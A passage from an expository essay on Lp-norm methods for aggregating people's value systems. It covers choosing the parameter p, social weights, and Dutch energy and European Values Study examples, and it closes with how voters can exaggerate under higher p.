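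The formula as printed also leaves out λ and only divides each norm by η, so a group cannot give one principle more importance than another. Three principles with 5, 50 and 500 supporters would count the same, although weighting principles by their support was one of the paper's reasons for combining them. Weighting each norm by λ/η would fix this.

Salas-Molina and colleagues find λ easier to interpret than p, but its meaning depends on the scaling. Equal values of λ give a rate of 1 in the plain sum and 46 in the re-weighted one. With λ/η, the supporters of p = 1 in Lycksele would need to outnumber those of p = ∞ by about seven to one before the consensus was certain to move away from the lowest possible maximum.

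## Choosing which ethical principle to use

Salas-Molina and colleagues leave the choice of p to whoever uses the method. They found that p = 3 and above resembled p = ∞, but claimed this only for the forest data. A larger study that all three worked on shows that this pattern, which would have made the choice easier, doesn't hold in general, and that changing p can reverse a result.

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) combined people's value systems in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*. In their definition, a value system includes a ranking of moral values and a view of which options serve each value. They compute one consensus for the rankings and another for the views. They present this as a step towards pluralistic value alignment, the problem of aligning an AI system with people whose values differ.

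### Five values in a Dutch energy consultation

In 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân consulted residents about energy policy. Each participant divided 100 points among six options, such as having residents generate their own energy, and gave reasons. From the points and reasons, other researchers had estimated how each person ranked five values. They had also estimated a table of ones and zeros for each person, showing which values were relevant to which options. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined 795 of these value systems with equal weights. The consensus positions of the values, where 1 is the top of the ranking, were:

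| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Cost-effectiveness and nature share first place at p = 1, cost-effectiveness leads alone from p = 2 to p = 10, and all five values tie at p = ∞. The five-way tie probably reflects the group's size more than its opinions. Among 795 people, each value is likely to be ranked first by someone and last by someone else, which puts every value at 3.

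Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ produces a "ranking" that no longer ranks anything, but the residuals don't reflect this loss. Judged by the residuals alone, the move looks worthwhile, because it cuts the largest residual from 3 to 2 and raises the mean by only 8%.

The tables of values and options are informative at p = 2 but not at p = 1 or p = ∞. At p = 1 every entry is 0, because no value was relevant to any option for more than half of the participants. The most common link, between leadership and the option that the municipality takes the lead, had 45.2% support. At p = ∞ every entry is 0.5, which no participant's table could contain. At p = 2 each entry is the share of participants who made that link, so the table shows which links were common.

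### Religion and permissiveness in 34 countries

The second data set comes from the European Values Study, a large survey. For each of 34 countries, Lera-Leri and colleagues treated the share of people who consider religion important in their lives as the country's preference for "religiosity" over "permissiveness", with 0.5 meaning indifference. They also used each country's judgements of divorce and of parenthood by same-sex couples, on a scale from −1 to 1.

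| p | Preference for religiosity, countries weighted equally | Preference for religiosity, weighted by population | Same-sex parenthood judged by permissiveness, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.187 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | 0.015 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.077 |

With population weights, permissiveness ranks first at p = 1 and p = 2, and religiosity ranks first at p = 3 and p = ∞. The consensus on same-sex parenthood also changes sign. The numbers at p = 2 and p = 3 are both close to 0.5, so the reversal comes from a small shift. A decision that depends on which value ranks first would still change.

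The population-weighted mean of the national shares, 0.495, is roughly what a poll of all the inhabitants would find. The egalitarian figure of 0.580 is the midpoint between Czechia at 0.22 and Georgia at 0.94, so the other 32 countries have no influence on it.

### Two meanings of a social weight

In the 2024 study, the population weights have no effect at p = ∞ because each term is w · residualᵖ, so the influence of w fades as p grows. The 2023 paper instead raises the weight to the power p along with the residual, making each term (w · residual)ᵖ.

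Suppose that a person with weight 4 gives a rating of 0 and a person with weight 1 gives a rating of 10. The consensus is then:

| p | 2023 formula | 2024 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| ∞ | 2 | 5 |

In the 2024 formula, a weight of 4 has the same effect as four people giving the same answer. This suits weights based on population, and it makes sense that they have no effect at p = ∞, where the number of people on each side doesn't matter. In the 2023 formula, giving a person a weight of 4 makes each point of their disagreement count as four. This would suit someone with more at stake, such as a resident who lives next to the proposed car park.

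A council that entered group sizes into the 2023 formula would give larger groups more influence than it probably intended. At p = 2, a group four times as large as another would count sixteen times as much for the same residual. The larger group would also keep an advantage at p = ∞, the principle meant to protect people outside the majority.

### Transition points and limit points

To help decision-makers choose p, Lera-Leri and colleagues propose two markers. One is the transition point, the p whose consensus is equally far from the consensus at p = 1 and the one at p = ∞. They call values of p below it utilitarian and values above it egalitarian. For the Dutch rankings, the transition point is about 3. By the published figures, the ranking at p = 3 is about 0.67 from the ranking at p = 1 and 0.72 from the one at p = ∞, and at p = 4 the distances are 0.75 and 0.59. For the European data,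 the transition point lies between 2 and 3.

The limit point is meant to mark the value of p at which the consensus becomes nearly the same as at p = ∞. It is 13 for the Dutch rankings and 15 for the Dutch tables, but only 6 and 7 for the two parts of the European value systems. So p = 3 is far from equivalent to p = ∞ in the Dutch data, where it lies close to the halfway mark.

The limit point is reached when raising p by one changes the minimum distance by less than a small percentage. That distance can settle before the consensus does. For a table of ones and zeros, if a share q of people make a link, the consensus entry for any finite p above 1 is 1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^(1/(p − 1))). The rarest link in the Dutch data had 0.4% support, so its entry is 0.40 at p = 15 and 0.5 at p = ∞. The consensus at the supposed limit point therefore still differs noticeably from the consensus at p = ∞.

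The transition point can also move when one person changes their answer. For five people with ratings of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 9, it is about 2.2. If the last person had answered 3 instead of 9, every p would give a consensus of 2, and there would be no transition point. A label like "utilitarian" or "egalitarian" for a given p therefore describes where the consensus falls in one data set.

Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot these zones for both parts of the value system and look for values of p that fall in the same zone for both. The decision-maker must then weigh the rise in the average residual against the fall in the largest residual. The markers are useful for comparing the options, but they cannot determine how egalitarian a group ought to be.

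### Matching the principle to the group

Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, give more direct advice. Serramia had worked with Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar on an earlier version of the value-system method. They recommend p = 1 for groups with similar value systems and p = ∞ for polarised ones. They think intermediate values of p carry no risk of ignoring either the minority or the majority, but admit that "finding p is hard".

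Their main example is participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and vote on ways to spend public money. About 6.5% of Paris residents (137,622 people) voted in 2023, and studies have found that low turnout favours wealthier citizens. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest using p = 1 when turnout is high and representative, and an intermediate p to give under-represented low-income residents more influence.

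But the effect of p depends on how far a rating is from the others, whoever gave it. If the wealthy voters' ratings range from 1 to 9 and the few low-income voters all answer 3, the consensus at p = ∞ is 5, and the low-income voters have no influence on it. Social weights are a better remedy for uneven turnout. If low-income residents are half as likely to vote, each of their votes can have a weight of 2 in the 2024 formula.

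The advice on polarised groups has a similar weakness. Opinions in the Dutch consultation probably covered the whole scale for every value, and p = ∞ produced a five-way tie.

Abia Alonso and colleagues also propose judging a consensus by the decisions it leads to, which they call Minimal Decision Divergence. In a participatory budget, the best consensus would fund a set of projects as similar as possible to the sets that each person's value system would fund. This makes the distance more meaningful, because a residual of 2 on a form matters little if it changes no decision. Their formula also applies p to one distance per person, so a person's many small disagreements add up. However, someone still has to choose p, since a group can minimise either the total divergence or the largest individual divergence.

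### Several agreements instead of one

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* gives each person a limit on how far they will move from their own value system. The algorithm links two people if their value systems are close enough for both of them, then repeatedly moves each person towards their neighbours while pulling them back towards their original position. As it runs, it drops links that exceed someone's limit and adds new ones that are within both people's limits. People who remain linked end up sharing a value system.

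In the experiments, the researchers set one limit for everybody, based on the distances between participants' value systems, instead of letting participants choose their own. For 876 people from the Dutch consultation, the smallest limit tested produced 45 groups, many with only one member. Larger limits produced 8 groups, then 3, and finally 1. With 8 groups, the option of making the municipality a major energy supplier ranked first in one group and last in another.

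This shows a division that a single consensus would hide. But a municipality often needs one energy policy, and eight agreements don't provide it. The researchers suggest different policies for different areas, which would work only if people with similar values live near one another. The limit also replaces p as the number someone has to choose, and it largely determines how many groups there are.

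The researchers report much higher individual utilities than under the 2024 method at p = 1 and p = ∞. Part of this gain comes from their definition of utility, which uses squared losses. Their algorithm is designed to maximise the sum of these utilities within each group, but they didn't compare it with p = 2, the single consensus best suited to squared losses. Splitting people into groups also can't reduce total utility if each group gets its own best consensus, and the total would be highest if each person were a separate group. A fairer test would compare the groups with p = 2 and subtract a penalty for each additional consensus.

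### Who decides

Salas-Molina and colleagues suggest setting the principle weights λ by the number of people who support each principle, which applies majority rule to the choice of ethical principle. If 90 people support p = 1 and 10 support p = ∞, then p = ∞, which protects people with unusual views, gets a tenth of the weight, and the people most likely to need that protection have the least say over how much weight it gets.

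Large groups would also count twice, because their members' judgements already shift the consensus at any finite p and their numbers would then determine how the method counts everyone's judgements. Giving every principle the same λ would avoid this, but a principle with one supporter would count as much as one with a thousand. The group could vote on the weights, but it would need a rule for combining those votes, and choosing that rule raises the original question.

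Under the 2024 guidelines, the decision-maker chooses p after seeing the result of each value. In the European data, an official who favoured permissiveness could choose p = 2, and one who favoured religiosity could choose p = 3. Either could describe the choice as a balance between utility and fairness. Fixing p before anyone sees the judgements would prevent this, but the transition and limit points would then be known too late to guide the choice.

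One could also ask people which compromises they find fair. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, showed American adults three health proposals that would affect three groups of equal size. One proposal might cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum of benefits, and the second has the larger product, known as the Nash product. Using the product penalizes inequality more than using the sum, but less than a rule based only on the worst-off group.

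When the sum and the product favoured different proposals, 54% of responses matched the product and 17% matched the sum, compared with 33% expected from guessing. When charts illustrated the proposals, between 67% and 76% matched the product. Participants also preferred the product to the worst-off rule.

This is some evidence for a principle between the two extremes, but it doesn't identify a value of p. The participants compared benefits such as money and waiting time, not distances between judgements, and no p in the consensus formula corresponds to the Nash product. The phrase "best compromise" in the question may also have steered people away from the extremes. A group could run a similar exercise with examples of consensus results before collecting its members' real judgements.

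### Higher values of p reward exaggeration

People who know how the calculation works may not answer honestly. Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye (2013), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location*, studied the same distance formula for placing a facility on a line. If two people live at 0 and 1, any p above 1 puts the facility at 0.5. If the person at 0 claims to live at −1, the facility moves to 0, where that person wants it.

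A rating scale limits exaggeration but doesn't prevent it. Suppose five people's honest ratings are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 7. If the last person answers 9 instead, the consensus rises from 4 to 5 at p = ∞ and from 2.8 to 3.2 at p = 2. At p = 1 it stays at 2, and the last person could move it only by answering below 2, which would make the result worse for them.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved a more general result for people who each have a favourite point on a line and like other points less the further they are from it in either direction. Among rules that use only people's favourite points, treat everyone alike and never choose a result that everyone would want to change, the only ones that give nobody a reason to lie take the median of those points, possibly with some fixed ballots added. There must be fewer fixed ballots than people.

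Fixed ballots let a group partly control how much influence the majority has. With five people and four fixed ballots at 5, the result is 5 unless all five people are on the same side of 5. For the ratings 1, 1, 2, 3 and 9, the result is therefore 5, the same as with p = ∞, and nobody gains by exaggerating. However, the group has to choose the fixed ballots in advance, so the result doesn't adapt to where the outliers are.

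When the goal is a higher p, the median may not minimize the distance, but Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that its distance is at most 2^(1 − 1/p) times the smallest possible one, which is 1.41 times at p = 2 and twice at p = ∞. No other non-random rule that gives people no reason to misreport their views can guarantee a smaller multiple. In the forest data, the largest residual at p = 1 was only 1.5 times the smallest possible one.

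Chan, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under $L_p$-norm Social Cost*, extended this to points on a plane, where each person's loss is the straight-line distance to the result. Taking the median of each coordinate separately is still the best rule that treats everyone alike, involves no chance and gives no one a reason to lie. The bound is the same as before for p = 2 and above, but it is 1.41 for every p from 1 to 2, so the median is no longer exactly optimal even at p = 1.

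They also analysed a lottery that uses the mean half the time and a randomly chosen person's answer otherwise. With n people, shifting an answer by one point moves the mean by 1/n, so the expected gain is at most 1/(2n). But the lottery also has a 1/(2n) chance of selecting the false answer itself, which cancels the gain. The lottery lowers the bound at p = 2 to 1.21, but few councils would want to tell residents that a randomly chosen person's answer had decided the matter.

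In *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) studied rules for combining sets of yes-or-no judgements. They proved that people can sometimes gain by lying under any rule that protects the worst-off person, and under any rule that minimises the gaps between people, the counterpart of Marx's principle. Rules that protect the worst-off person do at least ensure that nobody gains by abstaining or by reversing all their answers, which rules that minimise the gaps do not.

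The forest, Dutch and European data show no sign of exaggeration. Exaggerating would have been difficult for the Dutch participants, because researchers inferred their values from points and written reasons. The risk is greater when people rate options directly and know which p will apply. Announcing p in advance stops an official from choosing it to get a preferred result, but for any p above 1 it also shows participants how to exaggerate.
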